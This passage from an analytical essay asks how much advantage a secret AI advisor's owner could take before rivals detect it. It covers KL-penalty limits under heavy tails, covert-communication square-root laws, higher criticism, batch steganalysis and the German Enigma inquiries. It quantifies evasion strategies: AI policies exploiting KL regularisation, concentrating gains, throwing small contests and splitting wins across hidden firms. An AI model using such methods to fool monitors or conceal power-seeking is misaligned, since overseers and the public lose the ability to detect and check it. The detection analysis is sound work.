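Cohen and colleagues studied this weakness for a different reason. Developers often try to keep an AI safe by penalising it for straying from a model that imitates trusted people. They prove that, after an unprecedented event, a policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward while diverging fairly little from an ideal imitator, even if the people being imitated would never behave that way.

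The proof assumes an observer who considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more weight. One such hypothesis is that people behave as usual until the event, then do whatever best achieves a certain goal. Nothing before the event can count against this hypothesis, because until then it makes the same predictions as the hypothesis of ordinary behaviour. It loses weight only because its program is longer, and that extra length limits how surprising the optimal behaviour can be. The limit doesn't shrink as the observer collects more examples of ordinary life, and it covers everything the AI does after the event.

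In one experiment, an AI under such a penalty exploited the tendency of Mixtral, a language model, not to rule out simple behaviours. Cohen and colleagues call the result bad but not catastrophic.

The theorem gives an owner less freedom than it might seem. Thirty bits of extra program correspond to odds of about a billion to one, so a divergence that is "small" by the theorem's standards could still be enough for a rival to act. Real rivals may also dismiss a strange explanation that the ideal observer would keep in mind, or become suspicious because they understand so little of what is going on.

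An advisor that matches one rival's model of human behaviour can still be detected by a rival with a better model. Suppose humans never take a certain step, but the first rival's model gives it a 1% chance. If the advisor takes the step 1% of the time, its divergence from that model is zero but its divergence from real human behaviour is infinite. A rival who knew that humans never take the step would recognise the advisor the first time it did.

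### Rare plans with enormous payoffs

A *heavy-tailed* distribution has many more extreme values than a bell curve, because the chance of exceeding a high value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the values of human plans are heavy-tailed, the advisor can make the average value arbitrarily high while keeping the divergence arbitrarily small. If the values are light-tailed, as in a bell curve, a limit on the divergence also limits the gain, and the gain shrinks to zero as the limit does.

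The advisor would do this by behaving like a human nearly all the time and very occasionally choosing an extreme plan. Suppose it raises the chance of choosing a plan worth more than a high value h to c/h, where c is the gain it wants. The average value then rises by roughly c or more. The divergence is at most about c/h times the logarithm of 1/P(V > h). In a heavy-tailed distribution that logarithm grows more slowly than h, so the divergence falls towards zero as h increases. The exponential formula fails here because Z is infinite for every t.

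Suppose the chance that a human business plan is worth more than x million dollars is 1/x², for any x above 1. The average plan is then worth $2 million, and one in a million is worth more than $1 billion. Those rare plans are worth $2 billion on average. If the advisor recommends one of them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like a human, the average rises to about $22 million. The advisor's plans then diverge from human plans by only about 0.08 nats. If plan values followed a bell curve, the same divergence would raise the average by at most about 0.4 standard deviations.

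The same 0.08 nats would let the advisor recommend a plan worth more than $1 trillion about 0.4% of the time. Such plans are worth $2 trillion on average, so the average value of all its recommendations would rise to about $8 billion. But the theorem applies only if the tail of plan values continues forever, and real tails end. No market could pay for many trillion-dollar plans, and nobody has seen enough business plans to know whether one in a trillion is that good.

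The small divergence is also misleading because it averages over all the occasions when the advisor might choose a plan, and most of them reveal nothing. But the advisor is 10,000 times as likely as a human to produce a billion-dollar plan. After seeing one, a rival who had put the chance that its owner was using the advisor at one in a million would raise it to about 1%, and would still be right to think luck or talent more likely. For a trillion-dollar plan the ratio would be four billion, and the same rival would be almost certain that the owner was using the advisor, even though the average divergence is the same in both cases.

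The result therefore depends on using the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio and so gives little weight to rare but overwhelming evidence. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) compares it with the *chi-squared divergence*, which is based on the average of the ratio itself. With a limit of 0.08 on the KL divergence, the advisor can choose a one-in-a-million plan about 1% of the time. Applying the same limit to the chi-squared divergence reduces this to about 0.03%.

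The quantilizer is stricter still, but its plans in this example average $20 million, ten times the human average. It picks at random from the best 1% of human plans, those worth more than $10 million, so no plan is more than 100 times as likely to come from the advisor as from a human. Heavy tails therefore help a hidden owner even without very rare, gigantic wins.

A rare plan is worth choosing only if its value makes up for the evidence it leaves. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that would get a very high score from Starling 7B-alpha, a model that rates answers. The strings they found scored only modestly higher than usual, and the chatbot Llama 2-chat would almost never write them. Using the best string just 1% of the time would move the chatbot's output about 13 nats from its usual distribution and hardly raise the average score. A bizarre business plan that earned only a little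 more than a normal one would not be worth choosing either.

### Which decisions have such tails

Kwa and colleagues mention that financial returns are heavy-tailed. That alone doesn't give an advisor an enormous advantage, because V measures only the value the advisor can foresee when it chooses the plan. A lottery has a few enormous prizes, but every ticket has the same expected value to someone who can't predict the draw. Similarly, if a company grew enormously because of events no one could have predicted, the foreseeable value of investing in it was still ordinary. The better an advisor can predict such events, the more it can benefit from the heavy tail.

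Many decisions have no heavy tail of very large payoffs. A plan to cut a factory's costs, for example, can't save more than the factory spends. The largest foreseeable payoffs probably come from ideas that people can reuse cheaply, such as a drug or an algorithm. Hassabis describes how AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind program that searches for better algorithms, found a new way to multiply matrices, an operation that underlies nearly all modern neural networks. A small saving in a calculation that computers repeat constantly can be worth a great deal. Others can also check such an idea easily, so its owner would not have to explain how anyone thought of it.

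A huge win is conspicuous even when the plan behind it looks human, as the Omega team's media profits were in Tegmark's story. Tax authorities, journalists and competitors take an interest in anyone who suddenly becomes very rich, even if they have never heard of an advisor.

An owner can respond by refusing the most valuable plans. This cuts off the tail of the distribution, so the gain at any fixed divergence is limited again, but the owner may not lose much. In the business plan example, suppose the advisor chooses at random among plans worth between $10 million and $50 million. These are worth about $17 million on average, or about eight times as much as an ordinary plan. The average for all the plans in the best 1% is $20 million. These figures depend on an invented distribution, and the owner would gain much less if the tail were thinner.

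Refusing large wins makes sense only while rivals can still respond. An owner who wants a decisive strategic advantage might take modest gains for years and then accept one enormous win, if that win would leave rivals unable to act on what it revealed.

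## How much winning can pass for luck or talent

A rival who lacks the expertise to judge the owner's plans can still count the owner's wins. But luck affects results much more than it affects plans, so the rival may have to watch many contests to detect the advisor's help.

### The rival's best test

Suppose the rival has a record of the owner's results and must choose between two explanations. Under the baseline, the results follow a probability distribution P₀. If the owner has an advisor, they follow a different distribution, P₁. Let α be the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of a missed detection. A rival who decided by tossing a coin would have α + β = 1. The best possible test has

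α + β = 1 − TV(P₀, P₁)

Here TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ assign to the same event. If it is 0.1, a rival whose test flags 5% of innocent winners can catch at most 15% of owners who have an advisor. The test's *detection power* is the probability that it flags an owner who has an advisor, at a given rate of false alarms.

Total variation is awkward to calculate for a long record. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, a paper about hiding radio signals in background noise, get round this with two facts about the KL divergence. The first is *Pinsker's inequality*:

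TV ≤ √(KL/2)

Second, the divergence adds up over independent decisions, so n decisions of the same kind produce n times as much divergence as one.

To guarantee a total variation of at most 0.1 using Pinsker's inequality, the owner must keep the divergence of the whole record to 0.02 nats. Picking the best of 100 human plans produces about 3.6 nats of divergence that a rival who can judge plans could detect. Above 2 nats, the inequality guarantees nothing, because its bound is greater than 1 and total variation can never exceed 1.

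### The square-root rule

Suppose the result of each contest has variance s², and the advisor raises the expected result by a small edge d. The divergence per contest is then about d²/(2s²), and over n contests it is n times that. If the total must not exceed a budget c, then

d ≤ s√(2c/n)

and the total gain, n times d, is at most s√(2cn).

The edge per contest has to shrink as 1/√n, so the hidden gain over n contests grows only as √n. An owner who wants twice as many hidden wins needs four times as many contests. The formula has the same form as the one for plans, g = s√(2e), except that s now measures how much results vary, which may be mostly luck, instead of how much human plans differ in quality.

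In contests that an able person wins half the time, s is 1/2. With the 0.02-nat budget, the owner can take about one extra win in 100 contests, or 10 in 10,000. (Pinsker's inequality is slightly too strict here. An exact calculation allows about 1.3 and 13.)

Most owners would accept more risk than that. Suppose the rival raises an alarm when wins exceed the expected number by 3.1 standard errors. About one innocent player in 1,000 would set off that alarm by chance. The standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is 5 wins in 100 contests and 50 in 10,000.

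| What the owner accepts | Extra wins in 100 | Extra wins in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation of at most 0.1, by Pinsker's inequality | 1 | 10 |
| 5% chance of an alarm at 3.1 standard errors | 7 | 73 |
| 50% chance of an alarm at 3.1 standard errors | 15 | 155 |

In each row, the allowed number of extra wins grows only tenfold when the number of contests grows a hundredfold. An owner who accepts a 50% chance of an alarm can win about 65% of 100 contests but less than 52% of 10,000. The first row holds against any test that uses the results. The other two rows assume that the rival counts wins only once, at the end. A rival who keeps checking along the way has more chances to raise an alarm.

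The rule is closely related to the *square-root law* that Bash and colleagues proved for radio. Alice wants to send Bob a message without letting a warden, Willie, notice that she is transmitting. If she can use the radio link n times, she can hide a number of bits proportional to √n. If she tries to send more, then as n grows, either Willie becomes almost certain to detect her or Bob can't read the message reliably. Willie can catch her without knowing anything about her code, using a simple detector that measures the total power he receives. A rival who just counts wins is in a similar position. Bash and colleagues trace the law to the way the KL divergence behaves near zero, where doubling a small deviation quadruples the evidence.

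*Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (2015) extends the law to many links that carry only a limited set of symbols, which are more like win-or-lose contests. It also points out that Alice can't use her code repeatedly, because each transmission adds to the chance of detection. Similarly, an owner's allowance of extra wins doesn't renew each season. One extra win in each of 100 seasons of 100 contests adds up to 100 extra wins in 10,000 contests. That is two standard errors, and the total variation distance between records with and without the extra wins is about 0.68.

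The hidden fund in the earlier example earned 20% a year for twenty years, 12 points more than good funds, but rivals can average its returns to look for such an edge. Suppose luck gives annual returns a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and an alarm goes off when the fund's average is 3.1 standard errors above that of good funds. The fund would then have an even chance of setting off the alarm after about 15 years. A cautious owner who earned 14% a year would take about 60 years to reach the same chance.

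The rival can shorten those periods by removing some of the noise. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) models a case in which Alice's signal sits on top of public transmissions, and Willie subtracts his best estimate of them before he tests for her. How much she can hide depends on the noise that remains. A rival can likewise subtract the whole market's movements from the fund's returns. If that reduced the standard deviation from 15 points to 6, the 20% fund would set off the alarm in about two and a half years. The 14% fund would set it off in less than ten, long before the almost 28 years its cautious owner needed to multiply the capital by 38.

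### A few large contests

The square-root rule assumes that every contest is worth the same. Suppose contest i has a stake vᵢ, a variance sᵢ² and a small edge dᵢ. The owner wants to make the sum of vᵢdᵢ as large as possible while keeping the sum of dᵢ²/(2sᵢ²) within the budget c. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the answer:

Σ vᵢdᵢ = Σ (vᵢsᵢ)(dᵢ/sᵢ) ≤ √(Σ vᵢ²sᵢ²) × √(Σ dᵢ²/sᵢ²) ≤ √(2c Σ vᵢ²sᵢ²)

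The owner reaches this limit by making each edge proportional to vᵢsᵢ², so the advisor helps most where the stakes are high and luck matters a lot. Ahmadi and colleagues use the same inequality to show that Alice should transmit with the most power when Willie's noise is greatest.

Because the formula squares the stakes, a few large contests can account for nearly all of the gain. Suppose there are 99 even-odds contests worth $1 million each and one worth $100 million. If the advisor spreads 0.02 nats evenly, it adds one percentage point to the chance of winning each contest, and the owner gains about $2 million on average. If it divides the same budget optimally, it raises the chance of winning the largest contest from 50% to about 60% and hardly helps with the others, and the owner's average gain rises to about $10 million.

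A rival who only counted wins would be even easier to fool. The owner could win the $100 million contest and lose a small one on purpose, and the number of wins would look normal. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar possibility in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent objects such as images. A sender who has a complete statistical model of the innocent objects can escape the square-root law because she replaces part of the object instead of adding to it. An owner can do this with the number of wins but not with their total value, because there would be no gain if the value matched the baseline too.

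The rival's best reply is to weight each result by its stake. When the owner has divided the edge in the most profitable way, the best test multiplies each result's departure from expectation by dᵢ/sᵢ², which is proportional to the stake vᵢ. This amounts to adding up the money the owner has won beyond what an able person would expect to win. The test removes the additional gain that the owner could have made against a rival who counted wins. It doesn't reduce the hidden gain below the formula's value, because the formula already assumes the best test.

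Weighting also works poorly when very few contests are large. In the example, luck alone moves the owner's total winnings by about $50 million either way, so winning the $100 million contest puts the total only one standard error above expectation. That win also only doubles the odds that the owner has an advisor, since an able person would win half the time without one.

An able person would win nine even-odds contests in a row about once in 512 attempts, which isn't rare enough to set off an alarm that allows one false accusation per 1,000 innocent players, though ten in a row would be. So if a decisive strategic advantage depended on fewer than ten such contests, the results alone might never reveal the advisor. This is the most serious gap in outcome evidence. It is narrower for an underdog, who would set off the same alarm by winning three contests with a one-in-ten chance in each. Rivals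 can also examine very important contests closely when there are only a handful, and they may then find process evidence in how the owner won them.

### Talent that nobody has measured

So far the rival has known exactly how often an able person wins. The rival doesn't know this for a new firm, or for an investor whom everyone calls a genius. Suppose able people's true chances of winning average 50% but differ from person to person, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The rival then has to allow for talent as well as luck. An alarm at 3.1 standard deviations now requires about 22 extra wins in 100 contests, up from 15, and about 1,560 in 10,000 contests, up from 155.

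The difference is so large in the second case because luck averages out over a long record and talent doesn't. After 10,000 contests the rival knows the owner's true winning rate precisely, but still can't tell whether a rate of 60% comes from an advisor or from an unusually able person. The hidden gain can then grow in proportion to n rather than to its square root.

Radio engineers found the same exception. Alice can hide a constant number of bits per use of the link if the noise varies randomly, because Willie then lacks "a constant baseline" to compare with, as the 2015 article explains. She also benefits if Willie doesn't know when she might transmit, just as the owner would benefit if rivals didn't know when he started using the advisor. But *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and Zhou, 2016) warns against relying on the exception. The earlier analysis assumed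 that the noise was at the worst possible level for Willie, so it can't guarantee that Alice stays hidden at other levels. An owner would make the same mistake by assuming that rivals have no idea how good he is.

Rivals can also measure talent. An established player has a record from before it used the advisor. If that record covers 10,000 contests and the player's ability hasn't changed, about 220 extra wins in the next 10,000 would have an even chance of raising an alarm, far fewer than the 1,560 available to a stranger. The player may say the improvement came from practice or new staff, which is sometimes true. A new firm has no earlier record, so rivals would have to test its people, like the boy at the blackboard, where they couldn't consult a machine.

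Many more extra wins can therefore pass for talent than for luck, but the number is smaller in fields where people's abilities are similar and well documented. The 5-point figure is invented. If it were 1 point, it would take only about 350 extra wins in 10,000 contests to set off the alarm.

### What the rival already believes

Even with a good test, the probability that a particular winner has an advisor also depends on the *prior*, the probability a rival gave to it before seeing the results. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the results are with an advisor than without one. A ratio of 100 raises a prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 9% and a prior of 1 in 10 to about 92%.

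Suppose a rival tests 10,000 firms, ten of which have an advisor. If the test flags one in 1,000 firms without an advisor and half of those with one, it will flag about ten firms without an advisor and five with one. A rival who raided all fifteen would be wrong two times out of three, despite the test's very low false alarm rate.

The prior has less effect on how much the owner can gain. A rival who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs about 6.9 nats of evidence to reach an even chance, and one who starts at 1 in 10 needs about 2.2. But the hidden gain grows only with the square root of the evidence. In 10,000 even-odds contests, the owner could take about 186 extra wins on average before the first rival reached an even chance, and about 105 before the second did. A prior a hundred times lower therefore gives the owner less than twice as many extra wins. Bash and colleagues likewise find that knowing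 how probable a transmission is helps Willie, but the square-root law still holds.

No likelihood ratio can change a prior of zero. A rival who is certain that advisors don't exist, or that a particular firm could never have built one, will always find another explanation for the winning.

### The German inquiries into Enigma

The German Navy faced a similar problem during the Second World War. It used the Enigma machine to encrypt orders to its submarines, and the British could read them for much of the war. The British advantage came from intercepted messages rather than better decisions, but German investigators still had to decide whether the enemy's successes were ordinary or came from a secret source.

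By early September 1941 Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, had noticed that Allied convoys were starting to evade his patrols. The Naval Submarine League's digest of a 1985 article by the historian Timothy Mulligan describes the inquiry that began that month. On 19 September the naval staff told Dönitz that the enemy could not have broken the cipher, but authorised a full investigation. Nine days later he learned that a British submarine had surprised two of his boats at a remote refuelling point off the Cape Verde Islands. He told the staff that either the enemy had the ciphers or somebody had committed treason.

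The investigators examined four suspicious cases and reported in October:

- An intercepted British message showed surprising knowledge of submarines on their way to the South Atlantic. The boats had earlier radioed their positions, and one had sunk a tanker, so the investigators thought that radio direction-finding and sightings were a sufficient explanation.
- At the refuelling point, the British had sent a single submarine. The investigators thought a real trap would have involved more, and that this one was probably checking likely resupply sites. They noted that one of the German boats had named the bay in a radio message.
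- The British had captured a supply ship and a submarine, and might have an Enigma machine. The investigators believed that both crews had had time to destroy the most important codebooks, and that without those the British were unlikely to succeed.
- A British order about shipping routes seemed to reflect the German patrol pattern. The investigators put this down to sightings, air reconnaissance, direction-finding and excellent staff work, but they didn't rule out betrayal.

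None of these explanations was absurd, since direction-finding was real and Allied spies were active. But the staff had found an innocent explanation for each incident separately. To use invented figures, suppose each incident was five times as likely if the British were reading the code, and the investigators began with a prior of 1 in 1,000. Any one incident would have raised the probability to about 0.5%. If the incidents were independent, all four together would have had a likelihood ratio of 625 and raised it to about 38%. A single traitor might have explained several incidents, however, which would weaken the combined evidence for a broken code. In October, all fifteen Allied convoys evaded the German patrol lines, which was also consistent with a broken code.

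Joseph Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, written for American codebreakers and later declassified, describes a related German investigation and shows that the prior should not have been so low. According to Meyer, German army cryptanalysts found decoded German messages in Poland in 1939 and concluded that the Poles had been reading some Enigma traffic for years. They never found out how, but they corrected one weakness in their procedures and largely stopped worrying. Meyer suggests that senior experts may have been reluctant to believe that a few young mathematics students could do what they themselves could not. He thinks the naval command probably never heard about the messages found in Poland.

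The evidence was stronger by August 1943. The navy found that Allied forces had visited every one of its submarine meeting places during part of that month, and a German agent in Washington reported that the Americans were reading the submarines' orders. The navy still considered a broken cipher only a tentative possibility and preferred to blame radar and treason.

The historian R. A. Ratcliff is harsher than either account. In *Search for Security*, Ratcliff studied several of the navy's surviving investigations and concluded that the investigators used flawed methods and wouldn't seriously consider rather obvious signs that Enigma had been broken. They blamed spies and, above all, the Allies' supposed lead in radar and other means of locating ships. Meyer's account is compatible with this but puts more weight on the Germans' growing suspicion. By 1944, he writes, they behaved as though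 they knew the Allies were reading Enigma, but they thought someone had betrayed the keys. Historians know that Enigma was broken, so the signs look more obvious to them than they did to an officer who had real spies to worry about.

The case gives the owner some hope, because it suggests that rivals may notice something is wrong but look for the wrong cause. People who found a hidden advisor's profits suspicious might well look for bribery or leaked information first. But in the same war, after heavy convoy losses in March 1943, the Allies examined their own naval cipher, correctly concluded that the Germans were reading it, and changed it in June.

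### Acting on suspicion

Rivals don't need to be sure that a winner has an advisor before they act. A rival that wants to minimize its expected loss should act once the probability exceeds C/(C + L), where C is the loss from acting against an innocent party and L is the loss from leaving a real advisor alone. If L is 99 times C, the threshold is 1%. From a prior of 1 in 1,000, a likelihood ratio of about 10 is enough to reach it. A court that wanted 95% certainty would need a ratio of about 19,000 from the same prior.

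In nats, the difference is only 2.3 against 9.9. By the square-root formula, an owner who feared only the court could hide about twice as much gain as one who feared a state with a 1% threshold. The number of contests, their size and how well rivals know the baseline can each matter more than the standard of proof.

Some states might not wait for a rival to start winning. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that merely pursuing an AI breakthrough that could give one state a monopoly on power might tempt its rivals to act while they still can. If so, evidence of a suitable datacentre could matter more to them than years of results, though they would need some idea where the machine is before they could sabotage it.

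Precautions are much more likely, because a rival can take them without settling the question or knowing whom to blame. In a 1941 report, the German Navy found no proof of a broken code, but it still went ahead with a new cipher and sharply reduced the number of offices that could read submarine traffic. Allied codebreakers couldn't solve the new cipher for about a year. A firm that kept losing to the same competitor could similarly guard its plans more closely or stop bidding against it. The advisor's owner would then have fewer contests in which to use it, even if no one had made an accusation.

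## Spreading wins over channels that seem unconnected

Once competitors start avoiding a suspiciously successful bidder, its owner can keep bidding through a company they have never heard of. Premise 3 of the argument is that the owner can divide the wins among many such channels without anyone adding them up. How hard it is to add them up depends on what "unconnected" means.

Two channels are *statistically* unconnected if good luck in one doesn't make good luck in the other more likely. They are *legally* unconnected if no person or company owns or controls both. They are unconnected *to observers* if nobody has a reason to compare their results. A toy maker in Ohio and a wine merchant in Bordeaux would normally be unconnected in all three ways. If a hidden owner controls both, their luck is still independent, but they are no longer legally unconnected, even if company registers show no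 link. Keeping the secret then depends entirely on whether observers see a reason to compare the two businesses' results.

### The same wins, added up

Suppose the owner has twenty firms, and each enters 500 contests that an able firm wins half the time. With the advisor's help, each firm wins about 267 instead of 250. The standard error is about 11 wins, so each firm is 1.5 standard errors above the baseline. About one able firm in 15 does at least that well by luck.

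Together, the twenty firms win about 5,335 of 10,000 contests. The standard error of that total is only 50, so it is 6.7 standard errors above the baseline, which would happen by luck about once in 100 billion attempts. The extra wins grow in proportion to the number of firms, while good and bad luck partly cancel. If k firms each score z standard errors above the baseline and their luck is independent, their combined score is z√k. Dividing the wins among firms can therefore hide the advantage from a test on each firm, but a test on the total still detects it.

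If nobody adds up the twenty firms' wins, spreading the wins helps the owner only if an alarm at one firm doesn't make the owner lose the other nineteen. A single firm that accepted a 5% chance of an alarm at 3.1 standard errors could take only 73 extra wins in 10,000 contests, while the twenty firms together take 335. But each of the twenty also has about a 5% chance of setting off that alarm, because its own luck varies, and the chance that at least one of them does so is about two in three. To bring the chance of any alarm back down to 5%, the owner would have to cut each firm's lead to 0.3 standard errors, which leaves about 67 extra wins in all, slightly fewer than the single firm could take.

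### Twenty firms among a thousand

A rival who watches 1,000 firms will see about one innocent firm set off the alarm by chance, so an alarm at one of the owner's firms may not attract much attention. The rival would learn far more by adding up the scores of the owner's twenty firms, but doesn't know which firms those are. The table shows the expected combined score when the rival adds up a larger group, made up of those twenty and other firms that have no advisor.

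| Firms in the group | Combined score |
|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |

The rival could instead count unusually high scores. Among 1,000 innocent firms, about 23 would score above 2 by luck. If twenty of the firms belong to the owner, the count rises to 28 or 29. Chance typically moves the count by nearly 5 either way, so the excess is only about 1.2 standard errors. No other cut-off makes the excess much easier to detect.

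Searching for the most suspicious group won't work either, because the luckiest twenty of 1,000 innocent firms would have a combined score of about 10.8, well above the owner's 6.7. The rival has to group firms by something unrelated to their results, such as a shared lender or a director who sits on several boards.

The reason needn't be strong. If the rival drew up a billion groups of twenty before looking at any results, it would expect about 0.01 innocent groups to score as high as 6.7. The table also shows that a rival can mistakenly include many innocent firms and still get a high score. Narrowing the search from 1,000 firms to 100 would roughly triple the combined score.

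### The theory of a few weak signals

Statisticians have studied how to detect a few weak signals among many tests when nobody knows where the signals are. The best-known method began with a story that John Tukey told his students at Princeton in 1976. In the story, a young psychologist is proud that 11 of his 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, but a senior researcher points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed a second-level test, which he called *higher criticism*, to judge whether the number of significant results is surprising.

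Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended the idea from one significance level to many. If F(α) is the fraction of n tests that are significant at level α, their statistic is

HC = max over α of √n [F(α) − α] / √(α(1 − α))

Each value of α corresponds to a cut-off for the scores. The statistic is the largest excess at any cut-off, measured in standard errors. One suggested use is detecting covert communications when a few unknown radio frequencies carry slightly more power than usual.

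In their model, all n scores are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. If nothing is going on, every score has an average of zero. Otherwise a small fraction ε of the scores have a higher average, μ. They describe rarity by a number β and strength by a number r:

ε = n^(−β), with β between 1/2 and 1

μ = √(2r log n), with r between 0 and 1

A larger β means fewer raised scores, and a larger r means stronger ones. The *detection boundary* gives the strength needed at each level of rarity:

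ρ*(β) = β − 1/2, if β is at most 3/4

ρ*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is above 3/4

As n grows, the sum of the best possible test's false alarm and missed detection probabilities tends to zero if r is above the boundary and to one if r is below it. Below the boundary, the best test is eventually no better than tossing a coin.

Adding up the scores fails throughout this range because fewer than √n of them are raised, and chance moves the total by about √n. Looking only at the highest score works as well as any method when β is at least 3/4, but it misses some detectable cases when β is smaller. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary, even when the person using it doesn't know r or β. Part of the reason is that the most informative cut-off may not be μ. When r is below 1/4, it is 2μ in large samples, because innocent scores are much rarer there.

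The method can work very well on large sets of scores. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) simulated a million scores, about 1,000 of which were raised by an average of two standard errors. The statistic's values were well separated from those in simulations with no raised scores.

The owner's twenty firms are also on the detectable side of the boundary. For twenty scores of 1.5 among 1,000, β is about 0.57 and r about 0.16, and the boundary at that β is only 0.07. But the theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit. According to the 2014 review, when n is 1,000, a common version of higher criticism that ignores the most extreme scores needs a threshold of 3.17 to keep false alarms to 5%. The threshold is so high because the test searches many cut-offs for the largest excess, and at least one excess will be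 fairly large by chance. The owner's firms add only about 1.2 to the statistic at the best cut-off, so they would usually go unnoticed.

The simpler tests would also usually miss the owner's firms. With 5% false alarms, adding up all 1,000 scores would detect them about 24% of the time, and looking only at the highest score would detect them about 20% of the time. In simulations from *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020), the highest score was likewise about as powerful as higher criticism when raised scores were rare.

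If r and β stayed the same while the number of firms grew, the excess at the best cut-off would be about 2.2 with a million firms and 3.2 with 100 million, but few industries have that many. Donoho and Jin acknowledged in 2004 that the samples needed near the boundary can become "enormous". In one of their examples, 100,000 scores out of ten billion average about 1.5 standard errors. The expected excess is 2.29, still below the 2.50 they give as a guide to what chance alone produces.

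A greedier owner would quickly lose this protection. Li and Siegmund (2014), in *Higher criticism*, calculated detection rates for a case where about 20 of 1,000 scores have an average of 2.5 standard errors. With 1% false alarms, higher criticism detects them 68% of the time and a modified version of Berk and Jones's test does so 90% of the time, although the two tests have the same detection boundary in theory. An owner who raised each firm's lead from 1.5 to 2.5 standard errors would gain two-thirds more, but a rival using the better test would have a 90% chance of noticing.

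The rival would still know only that some of the thousand firms had an unexplained advantage. Li and Siegmund point out that signals can be strong enough to detect but too weak to locate. Knowing that such signals exist might be enough for the rival to take precautions against everyone, but not to confiscate anything.

All these calculations assume that each firm's luck is independent of the others'. Suppose the owner's twenty firms are all in shipping, so they share good and bad years, and the correlation between any two firms' results is 0.3. Their combined score falls from 6.7 to about 2.6, because a good year for shipping could explain much of their success. But a rival who knows how the results are correlated can allow for the good year. Donoho and Jin describe work by Hall and Jin showing that known correlations can even make weak signals easier to detect.

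### Hidden messages in many pictures

A similar mathematical problem arises in steganography. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* considers a criminal who wants to hide a fixed amount of data in the pictures on his computer. He can put a little in every picture or fill a few to capacity. The authorities have a detector that estimates how much hidden data each picture contains, but a single estimate is too unreliable to trust, so they combine the estimates from all the pictures. The parallel with an owner's firms is only mathematical, since firms also have staff and bank accounts.

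Ker found that the criminal's best choice depends on how the authorities combine the readings. If they count the pictures with a reading above zero, he should fill as few pictures as possible, because a huge reading counts no more than a tiny one. If they average the readings, how he divides the data makes no difference. If they estimate both the number of altered pictures and the amount of data in each, he should spread the data over all the pictures when he has little to hide and concentrate it in a few when he has more. Ker called the advantage of concentration counterintuitive and warned that it can't hold against every test, because authorities who counted only very high readings would easily find pictures filled to capacity.

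An owner would face the same uncertainty, because rivals are unlikely to announce how they combine results. Whether many small wins are safer than a few larger ones might depend on the rival.

However the criminal divides the data, the total he can hide from a given test usually grows only as the square root of the number of pictures, much like an owner's hidden wins. Ker found an exception for tests that use the average. If the detector occasionally makes errors so large that their variance is infinite, the average converges more slowly and the criminal can hide more. Business results can behave similarly, because one extreme success may make up most of the total for hundreds of firms. A rival could do better with a test that allowed for such extreme results, as Ker's third test does.

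Ker tried the methods on 14,000 photographs, in samples of up to 4,000. When the hidden data filled 0.1% of the total capacity, the tests were unreliable with 1,000 pictures but improved rapidly with more. They also required a detector with no consistent bias. On some other kinds of picture, the detector's readings were typically too high by 0.005 or more, on a scale where 1 means a full picture. Ker concluded that a bias of this size would cause a large number of false positives in a test of many pictures.

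A rival who adds up results across all the firms has even less room for error. In the example of 1,000 firms with 500 contests each, suppose the rival believes that able firms win 50% of the time when they really win 50.07%. That mistake raises the combined score by about as much as the owner's twenty firms do, though it would hardly affect the total for those twenty firms alone. The rival would therefore need to know the baseline extremely well to interpret a slight excess across a whole industry.

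Ker and Pevný (2012), in *Identifying a steganographer in realistic and heterogeneous data sets*, studied a case in which the grouping is already known. They used up to 200 images from each of up to 4,000 users of a social networking site. They looked for a user whose images as a whole stood out from other users', rather than judging each image separately. They could detect a user who hid moderate amounts of data, even among thousands of other users. In their case, a user's account shows which images to combine. The hidden owner is more like someone who posts from twenty accounts in different names, so a detector would not know which accounts to combine.

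### Bringing the gains together

Twenty modest fortunes may not be enough for a decisive strategic advantage if they stay separate. Suppose each firm has $50 million to spare, and the last step in the owner's plan costs $1 billion. The firms can pool their money by lending to one another or investing in the same venture, but either leaves records with banks and business partners, which creates some of the links that the rival needs.

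A link discovered late still exposes the earlier wins. In the example, each firm's results provide about 1.1 nats of evidence for an advisor, which raises a prior of 1 in 1,000 to only about 0.3%. If a rival learns that all twenty firms are connected, it has 22.5 nats of evidence. Linking three firms would be enough for the state that acted at a probability of 1%, and linking nine would be enough for the court that wanted 95% certainty. The owner therefore has to hide the connection between the firms for as long as anyone has records of their results.

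Even then, the rival would have stronger evidence against luck than against bribery, collusion or a gifted owner. A hidden owner could credit good management for the success of all the firms, as an ordinary conglomerate could, but would also have to explain the secrecy. People conceal ownership to save tax or avoid publicity, so secrecy wouldn't prove that the owner had an advisor.

Adding firms increases the number of possible links faster than it increases the gains. Twenty firms make 190 pairs, and forty make 780. A rival with a 2% chance of discovering the connection between any pair would find about four links among twenty firms, mostly between separate pairs. With a 10% chance, it would find about 19, typically enough to join most of the firms into one cluster. The rival doesn't need direct evidence linking two firms if it can connect both to a third. A modest improvement in tracing,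 perhaps with AI, could therefore expose most of the network at once.

The firms can also reveal their connection by acting together. If several of them sold shares in the same supplier shortly before it failed, a rival might suspect a common source of advice even without finding any transfer of money. But unconnected investors often read the same news and reach the same conclusion. In Tegmark's story, the Omegas own news channels for opposing political factions, ostensibly through different companies. Commentators notice a concerted push to calm old conflicts and reduce global threats, but don't discover that the channels have one owner.

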